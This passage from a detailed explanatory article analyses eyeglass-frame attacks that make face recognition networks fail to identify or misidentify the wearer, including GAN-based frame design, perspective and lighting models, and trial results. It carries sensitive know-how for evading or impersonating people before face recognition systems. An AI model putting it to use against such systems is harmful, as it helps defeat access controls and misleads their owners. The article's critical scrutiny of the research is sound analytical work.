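| 10 people | Sharif (larger frames) | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0.00% | 0.33 |
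| 143 people | Bauer | 100.00% | John Malkovich | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.99 |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100.00% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0.00% | 0.08 |
| 143 people | Sharif | 100.00% | Carson Daly | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.90 |

The thresholds were 0.85 for the ten-person network and 0.90 for the 143-person network, and the researchers chose both using their test photographs.

Dodging attempts succeeded 96% of the time on average across the six cases. The probability that the network assigned to the wearer's true identity usually fell sharply. For Bauer on the ten-person network, it fell from 1 to 0.01.

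Sharif and colleagues give no dodging rates with a threshold. A threshold can't hurt someone who only wants to stay unnamed, because the system then also withholds some of the correct answers. But it would make it harder to compare results with and without the frames. Bauer's pictures without frames had an average score of only 0.85 on the 143-person network, so a threshold of 0.90 would have rejected some of them.

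The average success rate for impersonation was 68% without a threshold and 54% with one, but no individual pair of wearer and target matched either average. Without a threshold, four of the six pairs succeeded about 88% of the time or more. The other two succeeded about 16% of the time, which fell to zero with a threshold.

Each session had 30 to 50 pictures, so Bauer's 87.87% must be 29 pictures out of 33, with the extra decimals cut off rather than rounded. In 16 of the 33, Jovovich's probability also exceeded the threshold. Sharif passed as Owen in 5 pictures out of 31, and Bhagavatula passed as Powell in 6 out of 37.

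Two of the published figures look doubtful. Bhagavatula's 88.00% and 75.00% cannot both be shares of the same 30 to 50 pictures, because 88.00% would require 50 pictures and 75.00% a multiple of four. The 2016 paper also gives Daly's mean probability as 0.90 in the table but 0.99 in the text. The text is more likely to be right. Every picture exceeded a threshold of 0.90, so a mean of 0.90 would require nearly all of them to have barely exceeded it. Neither problem changes the overall result.

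It is hard to find a pattern in the pairs of wearer and target that worked. Bauer, a 41-year-old white man, impersonated a 40-year-old actress well, while Sharif, a 24-year-old man, did badly at impersonating a 51-year-old actor. Impersonation was also no harder in these tests when the network knew more people. Without a threshold, the average success rate was 72% on the 143-person network and 64% on the ten-person one. Sharif and colleagues suggested that some targets are particularly difficult for some wearers to impersonate, but they expected refinements of the method to help even in those cases.

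They also point out that one success in six might be enough to get past a door that allows unlimited attempts. If the attempts were independent, five of them would succeed at least once about 60% of the time. Repeated attempts would work only if the door's recognition system had no threshold, because neither of the two weak pairs produced a picture that passed one.

At the other extreme, the 143-person network accepted Bauer as Malkovich in every picture, at a threshold that rejected about 8% of genuine images. The two rates aren't quite comparable because most of the genuine images were celebrity photographs, which vary far more than pictures taken in one room.

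The pictures in a session closely resemble each other because they show one person in one pair of frames in front of one camera, so thirty-three of them provide much less evidence than thirty-three independent trials would. The sample is better thought of as six cases of dodging and six of impersonation, all from three people who had designed the attack.

Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that their test conditions were narrow. They considered the conditions realistic for a camera that controls access inside a building, but expected street surveillance to be more challenging. In physical trials for their 2018 paper, impersonation with the 2016 method had an average success rate of only 31%.

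### The wearer who already had glasses

All three wearers dodged recognition at least 80% of the time, but Sharif reached that rate against the ten-person network only with a second pair of frames. When he wore the standard frames, the network recognised him in every picture.

The researchers' explanation is that Sharif was the only one of the ten people who wore glasses in the training photographs. If so, the network had learned to associate glasses with Sharif. Wearing a frame of any colour then made the network more likely to recognise him, and the pattern had to outweigh that effect.

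Larger frames gave the pattern more room, covering 10% of the aligned image instead of 6.5%, or roughly 5,000 pixels instead of 3,260. Sharif dodged the network in 80% of pictures with these frames, although the probability it assigned to his correct identity still averaged 0.35, far above the figure for any other wearer. He also needed the larger frames for his weak impersonation of Owen, but they were more conspicuous. The standard frames were enough against the 143-person network, presumably because some of the 140 celebrities also wore glasses, so glasses were no longer associated with one person.

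Sharif and colleagues offered this only as a conjecture, but they later found a related effect. For their 2018 paper, they trained new ten-person and 143-person networks and pasted glasses with non-adversarial designs onto test photographs. The ten-person network misidentified the wearer in 7.81% of cases and the 143-person network in 26.87%. They suspected the cause was that the training photographs of some people never included glasses. When they added two copies of every training photograph with generated glasses pasted on, the error rate dropped to 4.60% or less.

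In the 2016 trial, the wearers posed without glasses and with adversarial glasses, but not with plain ones, so the results don't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of wearing glasses. Even on Face++, a commercial service, randomly coloured glasses pasted into image files were enough to dodge recognition in several images.

Ordinary glasses probably do not explain the whole dodging result. Their misidentification rate of 27% is far below 100%, and they seldom produce a particular wrong name. In tests on the 2018 networks with randomly chosen targets, ordinary glasses led to impersonation in 0.79% of cases on the ten-person network and in fewer than 0.01% on the other. But 27% is an average over many people, and the rate could be much higher for someone whose training images showed no glasses.

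Bhagavatula's impersonation of Sharif on the ten-person network calls for particular caution for the same reason. If that network did associate glasses with Sharif, the association that made his own dodging fail would also have helped her impersonate him, and some of her 88% may have come from wearing glasses of any kind. A session of 30 more pictures in plain black frames would have settled the question.

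### What others reported

Journalists covered the paper widely in November 2016, and the figure they quoted most often was 87.87%. Nextgov's *All it Takes to Steal Your Face* (2016) reported that Bauer appeared as Jovovich with 87.87% "accuracy", and Boing Boing repeated the phrase. A recogniser's accuracy is normally the share of faces it names correctly, but this figure is the share of Bauer's pictures in which one network ranked Jovovich first, without a threshold. Digital Trends' *Stolen identity* described it as the computer's confidence in the match, but the mean probability was 0.78, and fewer than half of the pictures passed the threshold.

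News coverage also overstated the dodging result. Digital Trends and another news article, *These glasses trick facial recognition software into thinking you're someone else* (2016), both reported that the glasses hid the wearer in 100% of tests. That figure is correct for the image files. When the frames were worn, the success rate ranged from 80% to 100%, and the standard pair did not hide Sharif from the ten-person network. Both articles do mention that the researchers had not tried other distances or lighting.

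Face++ caused more confusion, because the researchers attacked it only with frames pasted into image files. Nextgov explained this correctly, but Identity Week's *Glasses confuse face recognition* attributed the worn frames' success rates of around 90% to Face++. Boing Boing listed Alibaba's "smile to pay" system among those fooled. Alibaba used Face++ technology for payments, but Sharif and colleagues never tested a payment system. They attacked a ten-person recogniser that they had set up on the Face++ service with their own training photographs.

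The researchers computed each pattern using the network itself and pictures of the wearer, without any pictures of the target. Nextgov mistakenly reported that they made the glasses from about 40 images of each person they impersonated; those images were used to train the recognisers. Someone who wanted to pass as Malkovich would therefore need a copy of the network, and collecting photographs of Malkovich would not help. That makes the attack harder to carry out than the news story implies, at least against a company that keeps its network private.

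The research literature also contains errors. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) states that the Carnegie Mellon frames fooled ArcFace, an embedding model from 2018. It cites the Carnegie Mellon team's later paper, which attacked networks built on Parkhi and colleagues' design and on OpenFace, a smaller model, but not ArcFace. The 2016 paper predates ArcFace. Komkov and Petiushko's hat sticker did target ArcFace, and the survey shows the glasses and the hat side by side in a figure about attacks on that model.

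Their sentence about the glasses is almost word for word the one in the news article *These glasses trick facial recognition software into thinking you're someone else*, but with "ArcFace" instead of "software". The claim therefore probably comes from a reworded news story, not an experiment.

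## 2017 to 2019: networks that draw realistic frames

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues required that their frames not attract attention, but they did not measure how the frames looked to other people. In *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2017), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues concede that the earlier paper had only conjectured that such attacks could go unnoticed. This preprint, dated 31 December 2017, replaced the direct search for frame colours with a neural network that draws frames. A revised and enlarged version, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, appeared in a journal in June 2019.

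### Why smoothness was not enough

Total variation measures smoothness, but nobody has a formula for whether a frame looks like ordinary glasses. Smooth frames can look unusual, such as one that fades gently from lime green to violet, and many people wear tortoiseshell frames even though the pattern is blotchy.

Sharif and colleagues first tried several rules of thumb. In one method, the computer started from a solid colour and adjusted it step by step until the recogniser failed, while keeping one or more colour channels fixed. In another, an evolutionary search looked for symmetric or repetitive patterns. Some of these methods had limited success, both at fooling the recogniser and at looking natural, and others failed completely. Symmetry was also a doubtful rule, since real glasses are not always symmetric.

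Sharif and colleagues also tried limiting how far each colour could move from the solid starting colour. In their user study, people could still distinguish these patterns, and the smooth ones from 2016, from real designs. They concluded that they could specify a natural look only by giving examples of it, so they turned to a method that learns from examples.

### Generative adversarial networks

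A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce new images that resemble a given collection. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) as a game between two neural networks. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image, G(z). The discriminator, D, estimates the probability that an image came from the collection. The researchers compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Each side's progress forces the other to improve, until the fake notes look exactly like real ones.

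Both networks train on the same quantity:

the average of log D(x) over real images x + the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random lists z

Training changes the discriminator's weights to raise this quantity and the generator's weights to lower it. Suppose the discriminator gives a real frame a probability of 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. The quantity is then log 0.9 + log 0.8, or −0.33. If the generator improves until its frame gets 0.6, the quantity falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4, or −1.02.

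The generator learns about the real images only through the gradient of the discriminator's output, which shows how each pixel of a generated image affects that output. The same backward calculation continues into the generator to determine how its weights should change.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for any fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p/(p + q), where p is the probability density of an image in the real collection and q is its density among the generator's images. An image three times as common in the real collection as among the generator's images should get 0.75. When the generator reproduces the collection perfectly, p equals q, so the best output is 0.5 for every image and the training quantity is −log 4, or about −1.39. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, describes the game's solution as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can improve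 by changing only its own play.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point only for networks of unlimited capacity, and real networks come without that guarantee. Two problems are common:

- **Weak gradients.** Early in training, the discriminator easily spots generated images. If it gives one a probability of 0.01, a small change in its raw score changes log(1 − D) by only 0.01 times as much, so the generator learns very slowly. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested raising log D(G(z)) instead, for which the factor is 0.99.
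- **Collapse.** If the generator trains too long without updates to the discriminator, it may turn many different lists z into the same image. For glasses, this would mean a generator that draws one convincing frame over and over.

### Adding the recogniser

An adversarial generative net (AGN) is a GAN with a third network, the face recogniser F that the attacker wants to fool. F is already trained, and its weights stay fixed. Training the AGN involves pasting each generated frame onto a photograph of the wearer and running F on the result. Feedback from the discriminator trains the generator to make frames that look more like real glasses, while feedback from F trains it to make frames that cause the desired mistake.

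Other researchers were also training networks to produce adversarial images. Sharif and colleagues consider work by Baluja and Fischer, whose network took in a photograph and returned an altered copy that a classifier would misclassify, the closest to theirs. Such attacks could change the whole image as long as the change stayed faint, whereas an AGN can change only the frame and has to make it look like a real design.

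Sharif and colleagues write the generator's objective as minimising

Loss_G(Z, D) − κ · Σ Loss_F(x + G(z))

Here Z is the source of the random lists z, and Loss_G is the GAN term, the sum of log(1 − D(G(z))). As in 2016, the plus sign means pasting the frame onto the photograph x. The constant κ balances the two goals and is unrelated to the κ that set the penalty on faint changes in earlier attacks.

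Loss_F measures how well the attack is going, so despite its name, training raises it. For dodging, it is the sum of the probabilities of everyone except the wearer, minus the wearer's probability. For impersonation, it is the target's probability minus the sum of everyone else's. Because the probabilities add up to 1, both formulas simplify:

- Dodging: Loss_F = 1 − 2 × (the wearer's probability)
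- Impersonation: Loss_F = 2 × (the target's probability) − 1

Suppose the recogniser assigns a probability of 0.90 to the wearer, 0.06 to the target and 0.04 to a third person. Loss_F is then −0.80 for dodging and −0.88 for impersonation. If a frame changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.93 and 0.02, Loss_F rises to 0.90 for dodging and 0.86 for impersonation. The maximum in both cases is 1.

### One update, step by step

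Training goes through the collection of real designs in small random batches and alternates between the two networks. In even-numbered rounds, the computer shows the discriminator a mixture of real and generated frames and updates its weights. In odd-numbered rounds, it updates the generator:

1. The generator turns a batch of random lists z into frames.
2. The discriminator's gradient gives d₁, the change in the frames' pixels that would make them look more real to the discriminator.
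3. The computer pastes the frames onto randomly chosen photographs of the wearer and runs the recogniser. Its gradient gives d₂, the change in the same pixels that would raise Loss_F.
4. The computer shortens the longer of d₁ and d₂ until both have the same length.
5. It combines them as d = κ · d₁ + (1 − κ) · d₂.
6. It passes d backwards through the generator and adjusts the weights so that future frames change in that direction.

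Imagine a frame with just two pixel values. The discriminator's gradient is d₁ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the recogniser's is d₂ = (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. Both call for a higher first value, but they disagree about the second. Step 4 shortens d₁ to (0.6, 0.8). With κ = 0.25, the setting that Sharif and colleagues chose, the combined change is

0.25 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.75 × (0.6, −0.8) = (0.6, −0.4)

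The second value goes down, as the attack requires, but only half as far as it would with d₂ alone. Without step 4, the result would be 0.25 × (3, 4) + 0.75 × (0.6, −0.8) = (1.2, 0.4). The second value would go up, because d₁ is long enough to outweigh d₂ despite its smaller weight. Shortening the longer gradient lets κ alone determine the balance between the two.

In the objective, κ multiplies the attack term, so a larger κ favours fooling the recogniser, but in the algorithm it multiplies the realism gradient, so a larger κ favours realistic frames. The setting of 0.25 refers to the algorithm, since Sharif and colleagues report it as a value for running the algorithm and explain that values closer to zero favour the attack.

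The algorithm therefore gave fooling the recogniser three times the weight of looking real. Setting κ = 0.25 in the objective would instead give the attack a quarter of the weight of realism. In the example, even with both gradients at length 1, the change would be (0.6, 0.8) + 0.25 × (0.6, −0.8), or (0.75, 0.6), and the second value would move the wrong way for the attack. The objective would need κ = 3 to match the algorithm's three-to-one weighting.

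A drawback of step 4 is that the combined change is tiny if either gradient is close to zero. This could easily happen at the start of an attack, because Loss_F depends on probabilities, whose gradient nearly vanishes while the recogniser assigns almost all the probability to the wearer. Adam, the optimiser Sharif and colleagues used, probably makes up for most of this. It is a form of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a consistently small gradient can still move the weights. In their trials, training converged faster with this Loss_F than with the cross-entropy loss they had used in 2016.

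Training stops as soon as the frames fool the recogniser, or after one pass through the collection of designs. Longer runs produced frames that looked conspicuous. If each batch contained 260 designs, as it did when the generator was first learning to draw glasses, one pass had about 64 batches and gave the generator about 32 updates, compared with 300 iterations in the 2016 attack.

### Teaching the generator what glasses look like

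So few updates can be enough because the generator already draws convincing glasses when the attack begins. To collect examples for it, Sharif and colleagues ran 430 Google image searches for words such as "eyeglasses" and "eyewear", often adding a colour, style or brand name. The searches returned 26,520 images, including some of cups, vases and brand logos.

They wanted only images of unworn glasses on a white background. They labelled 250 images by hand and trained a classifier to pick out the suitable ones. In their test, every image it accepted was suitable, but it found only 65% of the suitable images. It kept 8,340 images, so it probably threw away about 4,500 usable ones. That loss was reasonable because the generator would have learned to imitate any unsuitable images left in the collection, such as pictures of cups.

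The glasses in these pictures had different shapes and faced different ways, which made it hard to line them up with a face. Sharif and colleagues transferred the colours and textures of each pair onto a single frame shape. They separated the frame from the white background and used a texture-synthesis method by Efros and Leung to fill the fixed outline with a similar texture. The method involves chance, so they ran it twice per picture and got 16,680 training images. They also replaced every colour with the nearest one their printer could reproduce.

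The AGN needs no separate penalty for roughness or unprintable colours, because the example designs used to train its discriminator are all printable and the discriminator pushes the generator towards similar ones. This is a weaker guarantee than a hard limit, and some frames for the later physical trials still contained many nearly black or nearly white pixels that did not print properly.

The generator starts from 25 random numbers between −1 and 1. Its first layer turns them into a grid 4 cells high and 11 wide, and four further layers each double the height and width, producing a picture of 64 by 176 pixels. Sharif and colleagues chose these sizes by trying several and looking at the results. They trained the generator and discriminator for 200 passes through the collection, without any recogniser. During this stage, the discriminator's target for real designs was 0.9 instead of 1, a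 common way to prevent overconfidence. Every attack started from a copy of this pair of networks.

A trained generator can also draw many different frames, one for each list of random numbers, while each run of the 2016 attack produces a single pattern. The attacker can then pick the frame that works best or looks most ordinary.

### Tests in image files

Sharif and colleagues attacked four closed-set classifiers, all trained partly on photographs with harmless generated glasses pasted on. Two used the network by Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman, which has about 269 million weights, and two used OpenFace, which has 3.74 million. For each network, one classifier covered ten people and the other covered 143. Three of the classifiers correctly identified at least 98% of ordinary test photographs, but the 143-person OpenFace classifier identified only 86%.

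The tests used all ten people on the short lists and 20 random people from each long list, with three photographs of each. An impersonation counted only if the target's probability exceeded 0.92. A dodge counted only if another name ranked first and the wearer's own probability fell below 0.01.

They compared the AGN with the 2016 attack and with two versions that restricted the colours. One was projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack by Madry and colleagues that moves any value back within a set limit after each step. Here the limit kept colours within 0.12 of the solid starting colour. The other was the 2016 attack with a looser limit of 0.47, the lowest at which it succeeded about as often as the unrestricted attack.

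Every attack except PGD succeeded in all its dodging attempts. Impersonation separated them more clearly:

| Recogniser | AGN | 2016 attack | 2016 attack, limit 0.47 | PGD, limit 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkhi network, 10 people | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Parkhi network, 143 people | 88% | 98% | 82% | 3% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 90% | 88% | 78% | 11% |

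In these figures, the AGN fooled recognisers about as often as the 2016 attack, even though it also had to draw realistic frames. The 2016 attack had no second goal in this test, because Sharif and colleagues switched off its penalties for roughness and unprintable colours. The largest gap was on the 143-person Parkhi network, where the older method did better by 10 percentage points, but with standard errors of 5 and 2 points, that could be chance.

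The AGN may have had its own advantage over the 2016 attack. Sharif and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the generator produced glasses that met the criterion. If one such frame was enough, the generator had many chances per attempt rather than the single chance the 2016 attack had.

They also trained AGNs for six other frame shapes. Three did about as well as the original, but having more shapes did not raise overall success. Another network trained to detect attacks did not stop the AGN, although the frames that got past it looked less natural.

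To test whether their method worked beyond glasses, Sharif and colleagues applied it to handwritten digits. They trained one generator for each digit and produced 600,000 images. The method carried over, but only 8.34% of the images fooled a digit recogniser. Of those, they kept the tenth that scored best on a measure of legibility, which left 5,004.

### Do the frames look real?

For their user study, Sharif and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. The participants were 18 to 73 years old, with a median age of 29. The researchers said they were developing an algorithm for designing eyeglass patterns. Each participant saw 15 "real" designs and 15 attack designs in random order and marked each one as real or generated by an algorithm. All the pictures showed the same frame shape and differed only in colouring.

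| Designs | Share of judgements that they were real |
|---|---|
| "Real" designs | 61% |
| AGN, for image files | 49% |
| AGN, for printing | 45% |
| 2016 attack, for printing | 34% |
| 2016 attack, for image files | 31% |
| 2016 attack, limit 0.47 | 30% |

Across all AGN designs, the share was 47%. Sharif and colleagues had decided to call attack glasses inconspicuous if people marked them as real about as often as the "real" designs. The AGN designs as a whole failed that test, because the odds of getting a "real" vote were 1.71 times as high for the "real" designs, a statistically significant difference. But the AGN designs did much better than those from 2016, with odds 2.19 times as high for image files.

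The limit of 0.47 did not improve the frames' appearance, unsurprisingly, since a colour value that starts at 0.5 can still go anywhere from 0.03 to 0.97. Smoothness does not seem to have helped much either. The 2016 designs for printing, which presumably kept their smoothness penalty, scored only three points higher than the designs for image files.

An AGN's frames were less convincing when they had to meet extra requirements. Frames that also had to fool the attack detector scored 43%. Universal frames, meant to let many people dodge, scored 38%, compared with 52% for frames made for one person.

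Sharif and colleagues put more weight on the best designs than on the average. Half of the "real" designs got a "real" vote at least 60% of the time, as did 26% of the AGN designs for image files and 14% of those for printing. On this basis, they claim that many AGN frames look as real as real ones.

An attacker needs only one good frame and can choose from many, so the best designs matter more than the average. But the claim is slightly overstated. Sharif and colleagues chose the best designs using the same votes they reported, and some of those designs must have scored well by luck. With fresh participants, the top 26% would probably score slightly lower. The top half of the "real" designs would also score lower, but probably by a smaller margin, because luck usually has more effect on a smaller, more extreme selection.

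Another weakness is that the statistical test treats all the votes as independent, although each participant contributed 30 of them, and someone suspicious of one pattern is likely to be suspicious of others. The differences between the AGN and the 2016 attack are probably large enough to survive a stricter test. The smaller gap between 49% and 43% for frames that also fool a detector (p = 0.02) is less certain.

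A bigger limitation is that participants judged flat pictures of empty frames and never saw anyone wearing the glasses. The 2016 definition of inconspicuousness concerned people at the scene and people watching the camera feed, who would both see the frames on a face. A worn frame also has gloss, thickness and a visible join where the paper meets the plastic.

Participants saw the "real" designs after texture synthesis and colour correction, not as photographs of glasses, which may be why they accepted only 61% of them as real. If the processing made these designs look less real, the AGN designs had an easier standard to meet.

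The task could also have made the frames seem more conspicuous than they are. Participants knew that some of the designs came from an algorithm, and they had to inspect each one. A passer-by has no reason to do that, and even someone who finds a pair of glasses odd may not suspect an attack. A better test of whether anyone notices would have been to show photographs of the same people in plain and adversarial frames to observers who had not heard about the algorithm.

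### What changed between the preprint and the article

The 2017 preprint reported an earlier user study with somewhat different results.

| | Preprint, 2017 | Article, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 353 | 301 |
| Designs shown to each | 10 "real", 10 attack | 15 "real", 15 attack |
| "Real" designs marked real | 60% | 61% |
| AGN designs marked real | 47% | 47% |
| 2016 designs marked real | 41% | 31% (image files), 34% (printing) |
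| AGN designs for image files that matched the top half of "real" ones | 30% | 26% |
| AGN designs for printing that did so | 10% | 14% |

The results for "real" and AGN designs hardly changed in the second study, but the 2016 designs did much worse. The AGN's lead over them therefore grew from 6 points to between 11 and 18. This may be partly because Sharif and colleagues ran the 2016 attack without its smoothness penalty for the later tests in image files, but that would not explain the low score of the designs for printing. In both studies, AGN frames looked more real than the 2016 frames and less real than the "real" designs, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

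The preprint by Sharif and colleagues had no comparison with PGD or the 0.47 limit, and no tests under changing light. The AGN's success rates in image files are the same in both versions.

They also changed how they chose frames to print. For the preprint, they drew 48 frames from each generator, kept the 12 that worked best in image files and tried printed ones by hand until an attack succeeded. For the article, they describe printing only the best of the 48, which gives the attacker fewer chances to succeed by luck. Yet only three of the 24 success rates for worn frames, counted without a threshold, differ between the two versions.

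## 2019: trials with moving heads and changing light

The AGN and the 2016 attack fooled recognisers about equally often in image files, but their success rates differed widely when people wore the frames. Sharif and colleagues printed frames from both methods and filmed three wearers turning their heads. They then tested AGN frames again while a lamp changed the brightness of the room. To prepare the AGN for these conditions, they changed how the computer pasted each frame onto the training photographs.

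### Fitting the pattern to a turned head

The 2016 attack shifted and rotated the frame only within the plane of the picture. But when a head turns, the frame looks narrower, and the side nearer the camera looks larger than the far side. To capture this, Sharif and colleagues 3D-printed a pair of glasses with the same outline as the generator's frames and put green dots at known positions on the front. The subject wore these glasses in every training photograph, so the dots showed where the frame sat on the face and how it was angled.

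From the dots, the computer worked out a projective alignment for each photograph. An alignment of this kind takes a point (x, y) on the flat pattern and gives its position (x′, y′) in the photograph:

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

Each photograph has its own eight constants, a to h. Each dot gives two equations, one for x′ and one for y′, so four dots are enough to find all eight. The shared denominator adds perspective through g and h. If both are zero, the formula can only shift, turn, stretch and skew the pattern.

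An exaggerated example is a frame 160 pixels wide, centred on x = 0, with a = e = 1, g = 0.001 and the other constants at zero. Its right end moves from 80 to 74 pixels from the centre (80/1.08), and its left end moves from 80 to 87 (80/0.92). The frame also becomes 7% shorter at the right end and 9% taller at the left. At ordinary distances from a camera, perspective is weaker than this, and the narrowing of the whole frame as the head turns matters more. A turn of 17 degrees makes the frame about 4% narrower.

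If θ_x is the alignment for photograph x, the recogniser's part of the training objective becomes Loss_F(x + θ_x(G(z))). (The article describes minimising this, but Loss_F rises as the attack improves, so the generator has to increase it.) The pattern now had to work in poses the wearer had actually held.

### Modelling the light

A training photograph shows how the light falls on the wearer's face, but a pasted frame keeps the colours in its own file. Pasting a frame with dim-room colours onto a brightly lit face produces a picture that no camera would take. Sharif and colleagues therefore fitted third-degree polynomials that predict how a frame colour under the room's baseline light will look at another brightness. They took the approach from a computer-graphics method called polynomial texture maps.

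Suppose the polynomial for the brightest level, for a single colour value v between 0 and 1, is

v′ = 1.5v − 0.5v³

Under the lamp, a dark value of 0.2 becomes 0.30, a middling 0.5 becomes 0.69, a pale 0.8 becomes 0.94, and pure white stays at 1. The difference between 0.8 and 1.0 shrinks from 0.2 under the baseline light to about 0.06, so a pattern that depends on that contrast loses most of it.

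The polynomial also affects backpropagation, because the gradient for each colour value v is multiplied by the polynomial's slope. Here the slope is 1.5 − 1.5v², which is 1.44 at v = 0.2 and 0.54 at v = 0.8. For brightly lit photographs, training therefore pushes the generator more strongly to change dark colours than pale ones. The camera will still record changes to dark colours in that light.

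A formula that turns one colour into another can't represent glare, or a shadow across half the frame. Both could easily occur with glossy photo paper and a lamp to one side.

### Three wearers and four networks

The wearers were Sharif, Bhagavatula and Bauer, the first, second and third authors, who had also worn the frames in 2016. Their labels don't match across the two papers. In 2016, S_A was Bauer, S_B was Bhagavatula and S_C was Sharif. In 2019, S_A is Sharif, S_B is Bauer and S_C is Bhagavatula. S_D, who appears only as a target in the 2019 trials, also seems to be a different woman in each paper, since her age is given as 33 in 2016 and early 20s in 2019.

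Each wearer tried dodging and impersonation against the four closed-set classifiers from the digital tests, for a total of 24 attacks. The room had a ceiling light and no windows on exterior walls, and the camera was again a Canon T4i.

Sharif and colleagues collected 45 training photographs of each wearer, who stood at a fixed distance with a neutral expression and moved their head up and down, left and right, and in a circle. For dodging, training stopped early if the mean probability assigned to the wearer fell below 0.005. For impersonation, it stopped early if the mean probability assigned to the target rose above 0.990. The researchers then stuck the printed pattern onto the 3D-printed glasses, filmed the wearer making the same movements and kept every third frame. This gave about 75 frames per attack, or seven to eight seconds of film if the camera recorded 30 frames per second.

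Head poses in the trial covered about 13 degrees up and down, 17 degrees left and right, and 4 degrees of sideways tilt. Two random celebrity photographs from PubFig differ by an average of 12, 15 and 7 degrees in the same directions. The trial therefore covered roughly the range of poses in ordinary press photographs, with somewhat less tilt, but not the steeper view from a camera mounted high on a wall.

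### Results with moving heads

The success rates below are the share of video frames in which the attack succeeded, with no acceptance threshold except in the column labeled with one. The columns for changing light come from the lamp trial, in which the wearers kept their heads still.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging, AGN | Wearer's mean probability, AGN | Dodging, 2016 attack | Dodging, AGN, changing light |
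|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkhi, 10 people | Sharif | 100% | 0.06 | 0% | 93% |
| Parkhi, 10 people | Bauer | 97% | 0.09 | 98% | 100% |
| Parkhi, 10 people | Bhagavatula | 96% | 0.10 | 100% | 100% |
| Parkhi, 143 people | Sharif | 98% | 0.17 | 0% | 100% |
| Parkhi, 143 people | Bauer | 100% | <0.01 | 87% | 100% |
| Parkhi, 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | 0.03 | 82% | 100% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | Sharif | 81% | 0.40 | 0% | 83% |
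| OpenFace, 10 people | Bauer | 100% | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | Sharif | 100% | 0.09 | 36% | 75% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | Bauer | 97% | 0.05 | 97% | 100% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | <0.01 | 99% | 100% |
| **Average** | | **97%** | | **67%** | **96%** |

| Network | Wearer | Target | Targets tried | AGN | AGN, with threshold | Target's mean probability, AGN | 2016 attack | AGN, changing light |
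|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkhi, 10 people | Sharif | S_D, a colleague | 1 | 100% | 74% | 0.93 | 0% | 80% |
| Parkhi, 10 people | Bauer | Milla Jovovich | 2 | 88% | 0% | 0.70 | 63% | 100% |
| Parkhi, 10 people | Bhagavatula | Brad Pitt | 1 | 100% | 96% | 0.98 | 100% | 100% |
| Parkhi, 143 people | Sharif | Alicia Keys | 2 | 89% | 41% | 0.73 | 0% | 70% |
| Parkhi, 143 people | Bauer | Ashton Kutcher | 2 | 28% | 0% | 0.22 | 0% | 0% |
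| Parkhi, 143 people | Bhagavatula | Daniel Radcliffe | 2 | 3% | 0% | 0.04 | 0% | 16% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | Sharif | Brad Pitt | 2 | 28% | 23% | 0.25 | 0% | 50% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | Bauer | Brad Pitt | 2 | 65% | 55% | 0.58 | 43% | 100% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | Bhagavatula | S_D, a colleague | 1 | 98% | 95% | 0.83 | 67% | 38% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | Sharif | Carson Daly | 1 | 60% | 0% | 0.41 | 0% | 73% |
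| OpenFace, 143 people | Bauer | Aaron Eckhart | 4 | 99% | 25% | 0.83 | 92% | 100% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | Bhagavatula | Eva Mendes | 2 | 53% | 39% | 0.67 | 3% | 9% |
| **Average or total** | | | **22** | **68%** | **37%** | | **31%** | **61%** |

When Sharif and colleagues compare the AGN with the 2016 attack, they give its average for impersonation as 70%, but elsewhere in the article they give 68%, which is the mean of the table. The 70% is probably left over from their 2017 preprint, which reported 69.70%. Two changes between the preprint and the article account for the difference. Bhagavatula's rate for impersonating Mendes fell from 77% to 53%, and Bauer's for impersonating Jovovich fell from 91% to 88%.

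The thresholds were 0.92 and 0.82 for the smaller and larger Parkhi networks, and 0.55 and 0.91 for the smaller and larger OpenFace networks. They cut the average success rate for impersonation to 37%, and four of the twelve attacks never passed the threshold. The 0.91 threshold would be hard to use in practice, because with it the larger OpenFace network accepted only 59% of genuine images.

### One wearer behind most of the gain

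The AGN beat the 2016 attack at dodging by an average of 31 percentage points, but Sharif's four attacks account for 93% of that improvement. For Sharif, the 2016 attack scored 0%, 0%, 0% and 36%, an average of 9%, while the AGN averaged 95%. For Bauer and Bhagavatula, the 2016 attack already averaged 95%, and the AGN averaged 99%.

Sharif and colleagues compared the two methods attack by attack with a paired t-test and got a p-value of 0.03 for dodging. The test treats the twelve pairs of rates as independent, although four of them belong to each wearer. With one average per wearer, the three differences are 86, 3 and 4 points, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.38. The improvement may still be real, since the rate for Sharif rose from 9% to 95%, but three wearers are too few to tell whether such large gains are rare or common.

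It is also unclear why he was so hard to disguise. The explanation from 2016, that the network associated glasses with him, fits the later networks less well because they had trained on photographs of everyone in generated frames. The older method still failed to disguise him from any of the four. Perhaps the networks had learned something about real glasses, with arms and lenses, that flat pasted frames lack. Or his face may be easy for these networks to recognise. The article does not discuss the differences between wearers.

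The gain in impersonation is spread more widely across the wearers. The 2016 attack never worked for Sharif, while the AGN's success rate averaged 69%. For the other two wearers together, the average success rate rose from 46% to 67%.

### Twenty-two targets for twelve results

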